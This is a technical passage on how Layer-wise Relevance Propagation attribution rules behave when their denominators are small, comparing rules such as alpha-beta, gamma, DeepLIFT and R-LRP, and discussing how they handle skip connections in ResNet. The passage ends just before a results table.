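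The same participant asked whether the alpha-beta rule needs a similar change. The neuron with contributions of 3 and −4 suggests that it does. If it is an output neuron, its relevance is its score of −1. The z-plus rule assigns all of this to the first input, even though that input raised the score by 3, and assigns nothing to the second input, which made the score negative. With α = 2 and β = 1, the alpha-beta rule assigns −2 and 1, so both shares have the wrong sign. If α is instead applied to the contributions that have the same sign as z_j, the shares are 1 and −2.

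### Bounds that do not depend on the weights

In their 2025 paper on averaged heatmaps, Binder and colleagues prove that the alpha-beta rule's bound does not grow with the weights, unlike the epsilon rule's. Each share contains a ratio of contributions of one sign, so multiplying all of a neuron's weights by 100 leaves the shares unchanged. They show that if the total relevance starts at 1, then after t layers the positive scores sum to at most 2^(t−1) · (1 + β)^t and the negative scores sum to at least −2^(t−1) · β · (1 + β)^(t−1). For the z-plus rule, all scores are non-negative and their sum lies between 0 and 1.

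The bound does not depend on the weights, but it can still be large. With β = 1 and 16 layers, the range between the two limits is about 3.2 billion. Counting directly gives a tighter bound. Each neuron's absolute shares sum to at most three times its relevance, so after 16 layers the absolute scores sum to at most 3^16, or about 43 million. Both figures are worst cases, but only β = 0 prevents growth with depth.

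For the gamma rule, Binder and colleagues need a condition. They require γ > 1 and, at every neuron with positive contributions,

N_j / P_j < √γ

Without this condition, small denominators in the rule could make the scores arbitrarily large. Contributions of 3 and −4 satisfy it only if γ is above 16/9, or about 1.78. At γ = 100, the condition allows negative contributions almost ten times as large as the positive ones. The result does not cover the common setting of γ = 0.25, but the limit of 1 + 2/γ still holds there for active ReLU neurons.

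The experiments averaged heatmaps over 25 to 100 altered copies of each of 1,000 ImageNet images and measured the distance between two such averages. A smaller distance means the average settles faster. The table gives the median distance for the squared gradient divided by the median distance for LRP, with 25 noisy copies.

| Network and rule | Raw heatmaps | Heatmaps scaled to equal length |
|---|---|---|
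| ResNet-50, β = 0 | 447 | 2.2 |
| ResNet-50, β = 1 | 69 | 1.0 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny, γ = 1,000 | 1,235 | 0.4 |

Most of the advantage disappears once the heatmaps have the same overall size. For the last network, a transformer, the gradient settles faster. The theory covers only the raw heatmaps. Binder and colleagues also say they did not check whether the gamma condition held.

### Insensitivity to later layers

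If a rule's shares barely depend on the weights, its heatmap may not reflect what the weights determine. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, argue that the z-plus rule loses information about what the later layers compute, including which class the heatmap is meant to explain.

Sixt and colleagues treat the backward pass as a chain of matrix multiplications, one per layer. Under the z-plus rule, every entry of these matrices is a non-negative fraction. When two of them are multiplied, each column of the product is a non-negative mixture of the first matrix's columns, which draws the columns closer together in direction. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1, in which all columns point in the same direction. The heatmap then has the same pattern whatever relevance enters at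 the top, and only its scale or sign can change.

Two neurons per layer are enough to show the effect. Suppose that in every layer the first neuron passes 0.7 of its relevance to the first neuron below and 0.3 to the second, while the second neuron passes 0.4 and 0.6. The table shows how much relevance reaches the first neuron below when a total relevance of 1 starts at either the first or the second neuron.

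| Layers passed | Start at first neuron | Start at second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.556 |
| 5 | 0.572 | 0.570 |

The difference shrinks to 30 percent of its size at each layer. If the two starting neurons stood for "cat" and "dog", the explanations of the two classes would be almost identical after five layers. Negative shares can prevent this. If the first neuron passed on shares of 2 and −1, and the second passed on shares of −1 and 2, the difference would triple at each layer.

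Real networks have finitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how far the convergence goes. They propagated pairs of random relevance vectors back from the final layer and computed the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction. They used 200 images on each of three networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. The z-plus rule was among the fastest to converge, with a median similarity above 0.999999 even in the small network. LRP-0 did not converge. The common setting α = 2, β = 1 converged despite its negative shares, while α = 5, β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. Sufficiently large values of α and β avoid convergence but give noisy heatmaps.

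In one of their examples, VGG-16 classifies a photograph of a cat and a dog, and the z-plus heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" look the same. Using LRP-0 in the final dense layers and the alpha-beta rule in the layers below them, as Kohlbrenner and colleagues recommend, only partly helps. On VGG-16, the dense layers can then make whole areas of the heatmap stronger or weaker, but they can't change which details stand out within an area. On ResNet-50, the convergence remains.

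Sixt and colleagues also used a randomisation test, in which they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, and checked whether the heatmap changed. The z-plus maps stayed nearly the same. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder and colleagues reply that this test is a poor way to rank methods. They compared it with an occlusion test, which replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of an image with blurred copies and measured the drop in the model's score. Several LRP variants did clearly better on the occlusion test than the gradient, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients, although they did worse under randomisation.

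They give two explanations for the discrepancy. The first is that the usual similarity measure gives its best scores to heatmaps that have nothing in common, so a noisy method passes the test because of its noise. The second is that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. A uniform lake surface that the lower layers do not respond to should stay irrelevant however the upper layers change, and strongly active neurons will probably continue to dominate the output. Their theorem for a single neuron shows that if one group of inputs is at least ten times as active as another group of equal size, the weaker group has at most about a 3 percent chance of outweighing it under random weights. If the weaker group has 100 times as many members, the limit rises to 25 percent.

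These are good reasons against ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change. Binder and colleagues still accept that changing the parameters should affect the explanation, and would keep the test as a yes-or-no check. But they do not address the rank-1 theorem in their main text, and the cat and dog example involves no random weights. The occlusion results do not show whether the heatmaps depend on the class, because, as Sixt and colleagues note, ImageNet pictures mostly show a single kind of object, so a heatmap that marks the object regardless of class can still find the regions that matter.

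The two sides also tested somewhat different rules. The strongest evidence of convergence is for the z-plus rule applied in every layer. The reply, however, includes the variant with a separate β for each neuron, and its demonstrations on VGG-16 use LRP-0 in the dense layers and the gamma rule in the convolutional layers, with γ falling from 1 to 0.01. Sixt and colleagues did not test the gamma rule. It should behave like the z-plus rule when γ is large and like LRP-0 when γ is close to zero, so the amount of negative relevance it keeps probably determines how well it separates classes.

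In the 2025 paper, Binder and colleagues relate the dispute to their bounds, saying that independence from the weights explains why LRP has low sensitivity to randomisation. The same property therefore stabilises the scores and makes them less informative about the upper layers. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes reading heatmaps from such modified backward passes as showing the input information that the network used, instead of as scores for the inputs. On that reading, a z-plus map can show which parts of a photograph the network used, but a user who wants to know why it chose "cat" over "dog" needs a rule that keeps negative relevance.

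## Absolute values, equal shares, derivatives and rules without division

The alpha-beta rule prevents cancellation by giving positive and negative contributions separate denominators. Of the remaining remedies, some change the quantities summed in the denominator, one replaces the ratio with a derivative when the divisor is tiny, and one never divides by the contributions.

### Absolute values

In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach and colleagues propose a rule for Fisher vectors as an alternative to the epsilon rule. It divides the absolute value of each contribution by the sum of all the absolute values:

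R_(i←j) = |z_ij| / Σ_k |z_kj| · R_j

In the running example the denominator is 5.99, so the shares are 0.501 and 0.499. They sum to 1, and the amplification factor is 1 for every neuron without a bias. Contributions of 3.00 and −3.00 each receive a share of 0.5. The rule has no constant to choose, and its denominator is zero only if every contribution is zero.

The rule discards the sign of each contribution, which is why the original LRP paper used it as a counterexample. Every share has the same sign as R_j, so if a positive score starts the backward pass and every layer uses the rule, no input can receive negative relevance. In terms of the alpha-beta rule, each neuron has a β_j of −N_j / (P_j + N_j), which is −0.499 in the running example. The fractions that divide R_j are also non-negative and sum to 1, as under the z-plus rule, so Sixt and colleagues' argument about heatmaps that converge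 to one pattern should apply here too.

For Fisher vectors the loss is only partial, because the classifier gives each component a signed relevance before the rule divides it. Bach and colleagues tested the rules by replacing an image's local features, which describe its small regions, with random ones, starting with the most relevant. They replaced the first 10,000 of an average of 69,000 features per image and measured how far the classifier's score fell, repeating this five times for 5,774 correct detections. The epsilon rule gave the best heatmaps even though it does not conserve relevance, and they used it from then on with ε = 100. This value is less extreme than it looks, because each denominator is a sum over tens of thousands of features. For this classifier, keeping the signs seems to have mattered more for ranking regions than conserving total relevance.

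Raising contributions to an even power also removes their signs. The original LRP paper also covers bag-of-words models, which describe an image by how strongly its local features match a fixed vocabulary of visual patterns. If the model combines the features with a power p, Bach and colleagues distribute the relevance in proportion to z_ij^p. With p = 2, contributions of 3.00 and −2.99 receive shares of 0.502 and 0.498. With p = 3, the contributions keep their signs and still nearly cancel, so the shares are 100.3 and −99.3.

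#### Keeping the sign in the numerator

An obvious compromise is to take absolute values only in the denominator:

R_(i←j) = z_ij / Σ_k |z_kj| · R_j

The shares in the running example are then 0.501 and −0.499. They are small and have the right signs, but they sum to 0.0017, or 1/599 of the relevance.

Without a bias, the denominator equals |z_j| + 2 · min(P_j, N_j). For a positive pre-activation, the compromise is therefore an epsilon rule with a separate constant for each neuron, ε_j = 2 · min(P_j, N_j). The table compares it with a fixed constant of 0.1.

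| Contributions | ε_j | Passed on with ε_j | Passed on with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 and −2.99 | 5.98 | 0.17% | 9% |
| 300 and −299 | 598 | 0.17% | 91% |
| 0.006 and 0.004 | 0 | 100% | 9% |
| 3 and −1 | 2 | 50% | 95% |

The fixed constant suppresses weakly active neurons, while ε_j suppresses neurons whose contributions cancel, whatever their size. This makes ε_j a better filter for cancellation, but a severe one. Contributions of 3 and −1 are ordinary, yet a neuron with them passes on only half its relevance, so 16 layers of such neurons would leave 0.0015 percent of the output score.

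The formula needs a correction when the pre-activation z_j is negative. If an output neuron has contributions of 3 and −4, its relevance is −1 and the formula gives shares of −0.43 and 0.57, so the input that raised the score gets the negative share. Multiplying by the sign of z_j fixes this, but the shares then jump between about (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) when z_j crosses zero.

#### Restoring the total with a shift

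Nam, Gur and colleagues (2019), in *Relative Attributing Propagation*, combine absolute values with another way of conserving relevance. They observe that dividing by the signed sum fails because the numerators are much larger than the denominator.

Their method first makes all the relevances in the layer below the output positive, using absolute values and keeping the total. In each layer further down, it divides R_j among a neuron's positive contributions in proportion to their size. It divides an additional R_j · N_j / (P_j + N_j) among the negative contributions, also with a positive sign. The layer now holds too much relevance, so the method subtracts the surplus equally from all its active neurons.

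Adding a third input with a contribution of 0.01 to the running example shows the effect. The neuron again has a relevance of 1 and no bias.

| Contribution | After sharing | After subtracting the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 0.997 | 0.831 |
| −2.99 | 0.498 | 0.332 |
| 0.01 | 0.003 | −0.163 |
| Sum | 1.498 | 1.000 |

Conservation is exact and none of the denominators involves cancellation. But the input that lowered the neuron has positive relevance, and the input that raised it slightly has negative relevance. Nam and colleagues intend a negative score to mean low influence, not opposition.

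They report a sizeable improvement over other methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Two of their three measures check whether relevance falls on the object a human outlined. A rule that gives negative scores to weakly influential background regions probably has an advantage on these two measures, which do not identify the inputs that counted against the class.

The method still loses relevance when all of a neuron's contributions are negative and only a positive bias makes it active. P_j without the bias is then zero. With the resulting 0/0 set to zero, the inputs receive only the additional amount, which the shift then removes from the layer's total.

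### Equal shares at zero

None of these rules covers the case where all the contributions are zero. In that case, the original LRP paper gives each of the n inputs an equal share, R_j / n.

This case matters in practice for bag-of-words models, where a component with a value of zero can still have relevance. Some of these classifiers compare an image with training images component by component, so a visual pattern missing from the image can affect the score because a training image contains it. Bach and colleagues spread the relevance of such a component equally over all the local features to keep the total correct.

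Their two 2015 papers apply equal shares under different conditions. The original paper applies them whenever the contributions sum to zero, including by exact cancellation, while *Analyzing Classifiers* applies them only when every contribution is zero. Contributions of 3.00 and −3.00 therefore receive half the relevance each under the first definition but leave a zero denominator under the second. The absolute-value rule avoids this problem because its denominator is zero only when every contribution is zero, and equal shares cover that case.

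Combining LRP-0 with equal shares when the contributions sum to zero conserves relevance, but it does not help when they nearly cancel. In the table, the second contribution varies while the first stays at 3.00 and the relevance at 1.

| Second contribution | Pre-activation | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| −2.99 | 0.01 | 300, −299 |
| −2.9999 | 0.0001 | 30,000, −29,999 |
| −3.00 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| −3.0001 | −0.0001 | −30,000, 30,001 |
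| −3.01 | −0.01 | −300, 301 |

Equal shares apply only when the sum is exactly zero, and the shares still become extremely large as the sum approaches zero from either side. In floating-point arithmetic, rounding often determines whether a sum is exactly zero or just tiny, so the order in which a program adds the contributions could determine whether a share is 0.5 or several million.

Using absolute values removes the jump at exact cancellation, but a jump remains where all the contributions are zero. Contributions of 0.001 and 0 give shares of 1 and 0, however small the first contribution becomes, while contributions of 0 and 0 give shares of 0.5 and 0.5. No other choice of shares at zero would remove this jump, because a rule that depends only on the proportions of the contributions approaches different values depending on how the contributions approach zero.

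Equal shares also carry no information about the inputs. This hardly matters in a ReLU network that uses LRP-0 throughout, because a neuron with a pre-activation of zero has no relevance to share. In other settings, the equal split can assign relevance to a black patch of an image when that relevance comes from a bias or from the rule in the layer above.

### Shares that ignore the activations

The flat rule gives equal shares in all cases, not only at zero:

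R_(i←j) = R_j / n

The squared-weight rule, or w²-rule, takes account of the weights but not of the activations:

R_(i←j) = w_ij² / Σ_k w_kj² · R_j

The flat rule and the squared-weight rule both conserve relevance exactly. The flat rule's divisor is a count, so it is never zero. The squared-weight rule's divisor is zero only if all of a neuron's weights are zero, which a program can check in advance because the weights are fixed.

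Under the squared-weight rule, the same contributions can give different shares. If both inputs in the running example have an activation of 1, the weights are 3.00 and −2.99, and the shares are 0.502 and 0.498. If the activations are 1 and 2.99, the weights are 3.00 and −1, and the shares are 0.9 and 0.1. The flat rule gives 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases.

The rules gain this stability by discarding almost all the information they are meant to report. Neither rule determines a separate sign for each input, and both assign relevance to inputs that are zero. In a fully connected layer, the flat rule assigns the same relevance to every input. If a network used it in every layer, the heatmap would depend on how the neurons are connected and on the output score, but not on the image or the individual weights.

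The flat rule is more defensible in the first layer of an image classifier, after other rules have selected which neurons receive relevance. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* uses it there on VGG16, with the z-plus rule in the other convolutional layers and the epsilon rule in the rest of the network. Each first-layer neuron takes input from a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, so it gives 1/27 of its relevance to each value. This slightly blurs the map from the layer above. Similarly, in the last step of LRP for bag-of-words models, Bach and colleagues spread a local feature's relevance equally over the pixels it covers, since they assume no further structure within the region.

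Another first-layer rule uses the limits of the pixel values. If pixel i has the value x_i and can range from l_i to h_i, the rule replaces its contribution with

x_i · w_ij − l_i · w_ij⁺ − h_i · w_ij⁻

where w_ij⁺ is the weight if it is positive and w_ij⁻ is the weight if it is negative, with zero otherwise. Nam and colleagues use this rule for their final step. For a positive weight the term measures how far the pixel is above its lowest value, and for a negative weight how far it is below its highest. Neither can be negative, so the terms cannot cancel.

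Suppose pixel values range from 0 to 1, and two pixels both have a value of 0.5, with weights of 6 and −5.98. Their contributions are 3.00 and −2.99, their terms are 3.00 and 2.99, and their shares are 0.501 and 0.499. If both pixels instead have a value of 1, with weights of 3.00 and −2.99, the contributions are the same but the terms are 3.00 and 0, so the first pixel gets all the relevance. The denominator can still be zero, for example in a black patch where all the weights are positive.

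### Differences from a reference

DeepLIFT, the method in Shrikumar and colleagues' 2017 paper, explains a difference instead of a single score. It runs the network on the input of interest and on a reference input, such as an entirely black image, and compares the two runs. Let z'_j and a'_j be neuron j's pre-activation and activation for the reference. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule replaces the LRP-0 ratio a_j / z_j with

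Δa_j / Δz_j = (a_j − a'_j) / (z_j − z'_j)

An input's contribution becomes w_ij · Δa_i, its weight times its own change between the runs. These contributions sum to exactly Δz_j, because the bias is the same in both runs and drops out. If neuron j has a relevance of Δa_j · c_j, its inputs receive

Σ_i w_ij · Δa_i · (Δa_j / Δz_j) · c_j = Δa_j · c_j

So every layer conserves relevance even when the network has biases, and the scores sum to f(x) − f(x'), where x' is the reference.

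The ratio is the average slope of the activation function between the two pre-activations, so it cannot exceed the function's steepest slope. That slope is 1 for ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent and 0.25 for the sigmoid. A small Δz_j therefore does not make the ratio explode.

LRP-0 has this protection only if the activation function is zero at zero. In general its ratio splits into two parts:

g(z) / z = g(0) / z + (g(z) − g(0)) / z

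As z approaches zero, the last term tends to the derivative g'(0), while the first grows without limit unless g(0) = 0. For the sigmoid at z = 0.01, the first term is 50 and the last is 0.25. DeepLIFT with a reference pre-activation of zero keeps only the last term.

If the neuron in the running example has a sigmoid activation and a coefficient c_j of 1, LRP-0 gives its inputs shares of 150.7 and −150.2, which sum to its activation of about 0.50. DeepLIFT, with a reference that sets both inputs to zero, gives them 0.75 and −0.75. Before rounding, these sum to 0.0025, the difference between the neuron's activation and its activation at the reference.

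Using the derivative for every neuron would not conserve this difference. A sigmoid at z = 2 has a derivative of 0.105, so Gradient×Input gives its inputs a total relevance of 0.21, although the activation is 0.38 higher than at z = 0. The average slope between the two points, 0.19, gives the right total.

#### When the change itself is zero

If Δz_j is zero, Δa_j is zero too and the ratio Δa_j/Δz_j is 0/0. As Δz_j approaches zero, the ratio approaches the derivative, provided the function has one at that point, so Shrikumar and colleagues switch to the derivative when Δz_j is very small. This requires a threshold t for the switch.

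Replacing the average slope with the derivative causes only a small error in the total. For a smooth function, a neuron's total changes by roughly half the second derivative times Δz_j². For the sigmoid, this is less than 0.05 · t² per unit of c_j. For ReLU, the error is zero if both pre-activations are on the same side of zero, and at most t per unit of c_j if they are on opposite sides. With t = 10⁻⁶, even if a thousand neurons each had c_j = 1 and the largest possible error, the sum of the scores would change by no more than 0.001.

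A threshold can also be too low. Near 3, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 2.4 · 10⁻⁷ apart, so a threshold of 10⁻¹⁰ applies only to pre-activations that are exactly equal. Suppose two sigmoid pre-activations near 3 differ by that smallest step. The true slope is about 0.045, but the sigmoid's output near 0.95 can change only in steps of 6 · 10⁻⁸, so the computed slope is either 0 or 0.25. With a threshold of 10⁻⁶, the program would use the accurate derivative instead.

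DeepLIFT moves the difficulty from the division to the choice of reference. Sarpong and Commey list several common choices, including an input of zeros, the average input, a sample from the training data and a blurred image. The choice changes what the scores measure, and an input that equals its reference value always receives a score of zero. They also note that the Rescale rule approaches Integrated Gradients when the input changes are small. Both methods then reduce to the derivative times the change in input.

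Nam and colleagues use Gradient×Input results to represent DeepLIFT as well, on the grounds that the two methods are equivalent for ReLU networks. This equivalence requires a reference of zeros and a network without biases. For example, if a neuron has a bias of −1 and its pre-activation rises from −1 for the reference to 1 for the input, the Rescale ratio is 1/2 while the derivative is 1.

### Multiplying without dividing

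Nyiri and Gibaru avoid small divisors by leaving the pre-activation out of the rule. Their Relative LRP, or R-LRP, multiplies each contribution by the neuron's relevance and divides by M_j, the number of inputs to the neuron:

R_(i←j) = (z_ij / M_j) · R_j

In the running example, the shares are 1.50 and −1.495. Contributions of 3.00 and −3.00 give shares of 1.50 and −1.50, and contributions of zero give shares of zero. The rule has no parameter and never fails numerically in a plain network.

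The shares in the running example sum to 0.005, so conservation clearly does not hold in the usual sense. Nyiri and Gibaru claim that it holds up to a multiplicative factor which is the same for all inputs. A condition from *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* makes it possible to test this. If every neuron in a layer passes on the same multiple of its relevance, a rule changes only the overall scale. Under R-LRP, a neuron passes on

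Σ_i R_(i←j) = R_j · (z_j − b_j) / M_j

The factor contains the neuron's own pre-activation, so it differs from neuron to neuron and the condition fails.

The small network from the first section, with inputs 1 and 2 and output 6, shows the consequences. Its hidden neurons A and B have activations of 4 and 2 and contribute 8 and −2 to the output.

| | LRP-0 | R-LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of A | 8 | 16 |
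| Relevance of B | −2 | −4 |
| Multiple passed on by A | 1 | 2 |
| Multiple passed on by B | 1 | 1 |
| Relevance of x_1 | 7 | 26 |
| Relevance of x_2 | −1 | 2 |

At the first step, R-LRP only doubles the LRP-0 values. At the second step, A doubles its relevance again while B does not, and the score of x_2 changes sign. The LRP-0 scores are 7 and −1 and the R-LRP scores are 26 and 2, so the two pairs do not differ by a common factor. The positive score for x_2 is wrong because x_2 lowers the output, which rises from 6 to 7 when x_2 is set to zero.

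R-LRP closely resembles the epsilon rule with a very large constant, which gives an input approximately z_ij / ε of the neuron's relevance, except that R-LRP uses M_j in place of ε. In a fully connected ReLU network, M_j is the same for all neurons in a layer, so the two rules produce the same pattern, dominated by strongly active neurons. R-LRP has no parameter to tune because it fixes the constant at an extreme value.

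The full definition also multiplies an input's total by the fraction of the next layer's neurons it connects to, and in convolutional layers this fraction varies with position. With 3 × 3 filters and a border of added zeros, an interior pixel feeds nine neurons of each filter's output, while a corner pixel feeds only four. The corner pixel's total already has fewer terms, and the smaller fraction reduces it further.

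Nyiri and Gibaru make an exception for networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's values past the next few layers and add them back in. They found artefacts in the heatmaps when the scores from the two branches had different magnitudes, which would not happen if a single factor applied everywhere. They therefore rescale each branch so that its total is the same at both ends, which means dividing by a sum of signed scores. If a branch consisted only of the running example, that sum would be 0.005, and restoring a total of 1 would multiply 1.50 and −1.495 by 200, giving 300 and −299 again.

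Their experiments do not settle whether the imbalance matters in practice. On a modified version of MNIST, they kept only the pixels with the highest scores, made the rest black and measured the accuracy of a small convolutional network. Accuracy quickly passed 95 percent with all the methods. When they ranked the pixels by absolute score, accuracy with R-LRP exceeded 98 percent for every digit with only 5 percent of the pixels kept.

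These accuracies show that the rule can find important pixels, but not whether the signs and sizes of its scores are correct. The main evidence for R-LRP over the other rules is how closely the selected pixels follow the object. The MNIST comparison tested epsilon rules with constants of 0.01 and 0.001, but not an epsilon rule with a large constant, which R-LRP resembles.

### Renormalising the shares

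If a rule passes on the wrong total, a program can divide the shares by their sum. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* makes this step part of the definition of relevance. It assigns a score to every walk, a path through one neuron in each layer, and requires these scores to sum to 1. The relevance of any set of neurons is the sum of the scores of the walks that pass through it. These relevance values resemble probabilities but can be negative.

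To build these scores, the user first chooses an unnormalised value T_ij for each connection. For the gamma rule, it is the contribution with its positive part enlarged, plus a small constant ε. The framework then divides by the total for each neuron:

R_(i←j) = T_ij / Σ_k T_kj · R_j

The shares sum to R_j whichever values the user chooses. The output relevances go through the same step, so the total is 1 in every layer.

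Normalisation works well when a rule is wrong only in scale. In one test, a recurrent network read 100 symbols, of which only the 80th determined the answer. An alpha-beta rule with α = 1.5 and β = 0 made the relevance explode at the early steps, while the normalised version gave the 80th symbol by far the highest score. If each step passes on 1.5 times the relevance it receives, the relevance grows by a factor of about 8 · 10¹³ over the 79 steps from the 80th symbol back to the first. However, a standard choice of weights, with α − β = 1, would have avoided this source of growth.

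Renormalisation fails when the sum it divides by is close to zero. The framework requires every such sum to be positive. The running example's sum of 0.01 meets this requirement, but with γ and ε at zero, its shares are 300 and −299. The table shows what happens when a program renormalises the shares from other rules.

| Rule | Shares | Sum | Renormalised shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon rule, ε = 0.1 | 27.3, −27.2 | 0.09 | 300, −299 |
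| Sign in the numerator, absolute values below | 0.501, −0.499 | 0.0017 | 300, −299 |
| R-LRP | 1.50, −1.495 | 0.005 | 300, −299 |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 1.5, β = 0 | 1.5, 0 | 1.5 | 1, 0 |
| Absolute values | 0.501, 0.499 | 1 | 0.501, 0.499 |

The first three rules multiply all of a neuron's contributions by the same factor. Renormalisation cancels that factor and returns LRP-0, which undoes the reduction that made the shares small. Only rules that change the proportions between the contributions still differ from LRP-0 after renormalisation.

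The framework's program adds the constant ε to every T_ij, not just to the denominator, so ε changes the proportions. If all n contributions are zero, each input receives ε / (n · ε) = 1/n of the relevance, which reproduces equal shares without a special case. This method also conserves relevance exactly. But with γ at zero and ε = 0.01, contributions of 3.00 and −3.00 become 3.01 and −2.99, which sum to 0.02 and give shares of 150.5 and −149.5. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the shares are about ±1.5 million.

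Because this constant does not depend on the sign of the sum, it can also make the sum zero. With ε = 0.01, contributions of 2.98 and −3.00 become 2.99 and −2.99, which sum to zero. The requirement of a positive sum excludes this case, but read literally it also excludes every neuron whose contributions sum to a negative number, including most inactive neurons in a ReLU network. A negative sum causes no problem if the neuron has no relevance to share, but it can when a positive bias keeps the neuron active, because the framework assigns no relevance to biases. For example, contributions of 3.00 and −3.01 with a bias of 1 give an activation of 0.99, but the contributions sum to −0.01, so the shares are −300 and 301.

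In practice, such neurons need not ruin the result. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* tests its scores with γ and ε set to zero on a network with hidden layers of 256 and 128 neurons, trained on MNIST. For pairs of neurons in the two hidden layers, the scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the joint effect of removing the neurons, compared with 0.46 for the sum of their separate LRP scores. For triples that also included an input pixel, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.01. The near-zero sums were evidently too rare in a network of this size, or had too little relevance, to spoil the scores for pairs. The weaker result for triples could have other causes, because the effect of removing all three together is also harder to predict.

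## Skip connections, gates and attention

The rules so far distribute a neuron's relevance among the weighted inputs it adds. Many modern networks also add the outputs of two branches, multiply one signal by another, or rescale a group of values together. Each operation needs a propagation rule, and several proposed rules divide by a quantity that can be close to zero.

### Skip connections

A residual block computes a correction F(x) and adds it to its own input x:

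y = x + F(x)

The path that carries x past the block is called a skip connection. ResNet image classifiers and transformers, the networks behind current language models, consist largely of blocks with skip connections. Each value of y is the sum of one contribution from each branch, and LRP-0 divides by that sum. If the skip connection carries 3.00 and the block outputs −2.99, LRP-0 splits a relevance of 1 into shares of 300 and −299. Such near-cancellation is not unusual, because a block that removes a feature from its input has to output roughly −x.

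*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) uses a similar example to show that conservation does not prevent the explosion. Two branches carry e^a and 1 − e^a for some large a. They sum to 1, so a relevance of 1 is split into shares of e^a and 1 − e^a, which are 300 and −299 if e^a is 300. The denominator is 1, not close to zero, so a stabiliser of ordinary size would hardly change the shares.

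In a ReLU network that uses LRP-0 throughout, a small sum y = x + F(x) at a skip connection is as harmless as a small pre-activation elsewhere. The relevance of y is y · c for some finite coefficient c, so the branches receive x · c and F(x) · c. *REACH* (2026), which uses relevance to compress networks that estimate wireless channels for vehicles, uses Gradient×Input because the chain rule passes the same derivative to both branches without dividing by their sum.

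*REACH* also explains why the epsilon rule only partly solves the problem here. The sum can be small because the branches cancel, or because both carry little energy, as when the radio signal fades. In the second case no correction is needed, but the stabiliser still absorbs much of the relevance, as it does at any weakly active neuron.

### The ResNet50 heatmaps in Zennit

The best-documented failure at skip connections comes from a discussion among Zennit users and developers, in which a user reported that heatmaps for ResNet50 concentrated all the relevance in a few spots. The user reproduced the fault on a photograph of a castle with the pixel-range rule in the first layer, the gamma rule (γ = 0.25) in the lower layers, the scaled epsilon rule in the middle and the epsilon rule with ε = 0 at the top. Other images and rule combinations gave similar results. The remaining pixels had relevance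 too, but it was too small to see next to the extreme values until the user changed the colour scale.

The user traced the fault to small denominators and tried several versions of the function that stabilises them. The heatmap depended heavily on which version they used. The user had also seen the same fault in a separate implementation of LRP on VGG16, which has no skip connections, so skip connections were not the only cause.

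A Zennit developer had seen the problem before, including in unrelated software, when combining the gamma rule with a method for ResNet that splits relevance between the two branches according to their contributions. One participant ran the developer's layer-by-layer check on the smaller ResNet18 with biases switched off. The default settings gave a broken result, while γ = 4 with ε = 10⁻⁶ did better.

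Another participant suspected the gamma rule, whose denominator can reach zero at neurons with a negative pre-activation. Such neurons can have relevance in a ResNet because there is no ReLU between a block's last convolution and the addition. For example, if the convolution outputs −1 and the skip connection carries 3, their sum is 2, which is active. If that sum has a relevance of 2, LRP-0 gives 3 to the skip connection and −1 to the convolution's neuron.

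Suppose the −1 came from contributions of 3 and −4. The table shows how different rules continue from there.

| Rule for the convolution | Skip connection | Contribution of 3 | Contribution of −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | 3 | −4 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 0.25 | 3 | 15 | −16 |
| Sign-matched gamma rule, γ = 0.25 | 3 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Gamma rule, addition merged with the convolution | 2.14 | 2.14 | −2.29 |

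Every row sums to 2, so all of them would pass a conservation check. The sign-matched rule, the participant's repair from the discussion of the gamma rule, enlarges the contributions that have the same sign as the pre-activation. It keeps the shares small here, which is consistent with the bounded totals in the participant's trial.

The last row uses an idea from *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, which copies the skipped values through the intermediate layers with a weight of 1, so that the addition becomes part of an ordinary layer. The skip value of 3 is then added to the neuron's other contributions, 3 and −4, which makes its pre-activation 2 instead of −1. The ordinary gamma rule is safe for a positive pre-activation. After training, batch normalisation is a fixed rescaling that can be folded into the weights. The addition in ResNet then directly follows the convolution,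 so the two can be merged.

The discussion also identified a cause unrelated to division. Some skip connections in ResNet50 shrink the feature maps with a 1 × 1 convolution that reads only every second position in each direction. Three quarters of the positions therefore receive no relevance through that path, which leaves an artefact in the heatmap. The participant who pointed this out thought it might add to the concentration of relevance in a few spots, and saw no remedy except excluding those connections.

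The developer concluded that there was "no global solution" to build into the library, and proposed more options for the stabiliser instead. That seems right because there are at least two separate causes, although the sign-matched rule removes one of them.

### Splitting an addition by absolute values

The denominator at an addition cannot cancel if it contains absolute values. Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, give each branch a share in proportion to the size of its output:

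R_skip = |x| / (|x| + |F(x)|) · R

R_block = |F(x)| / (|x| + |F(x)|) · R

Splitting relevance in proportion to absolute values gives branches of 3.00 and −2.99 shares of 0.501 and 0.499. Otsuki and colleagues compare this with an equal split, and use the z-plus rule in the other layers. In the block from the table above, the absolute-value split combined with z-plus gives 1.5 to the skip connection, 0.5 to the contribution of 3, and nothing to the contribution of −4. The signs are defensible, but the map no longer shows evidence against the class.

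To test the rules, they added pixels to a blank image in order of relevance, then in a second run deleted pixels from the full image in the same order. The score is the area under the class-probability curve from the first run minus the area under the curve from the second. The table gives the results for ResNet50 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. In its first two rows, skip connections that carry x unchanged receive no relevance, and the split applies only where the skip connection has its own weights.

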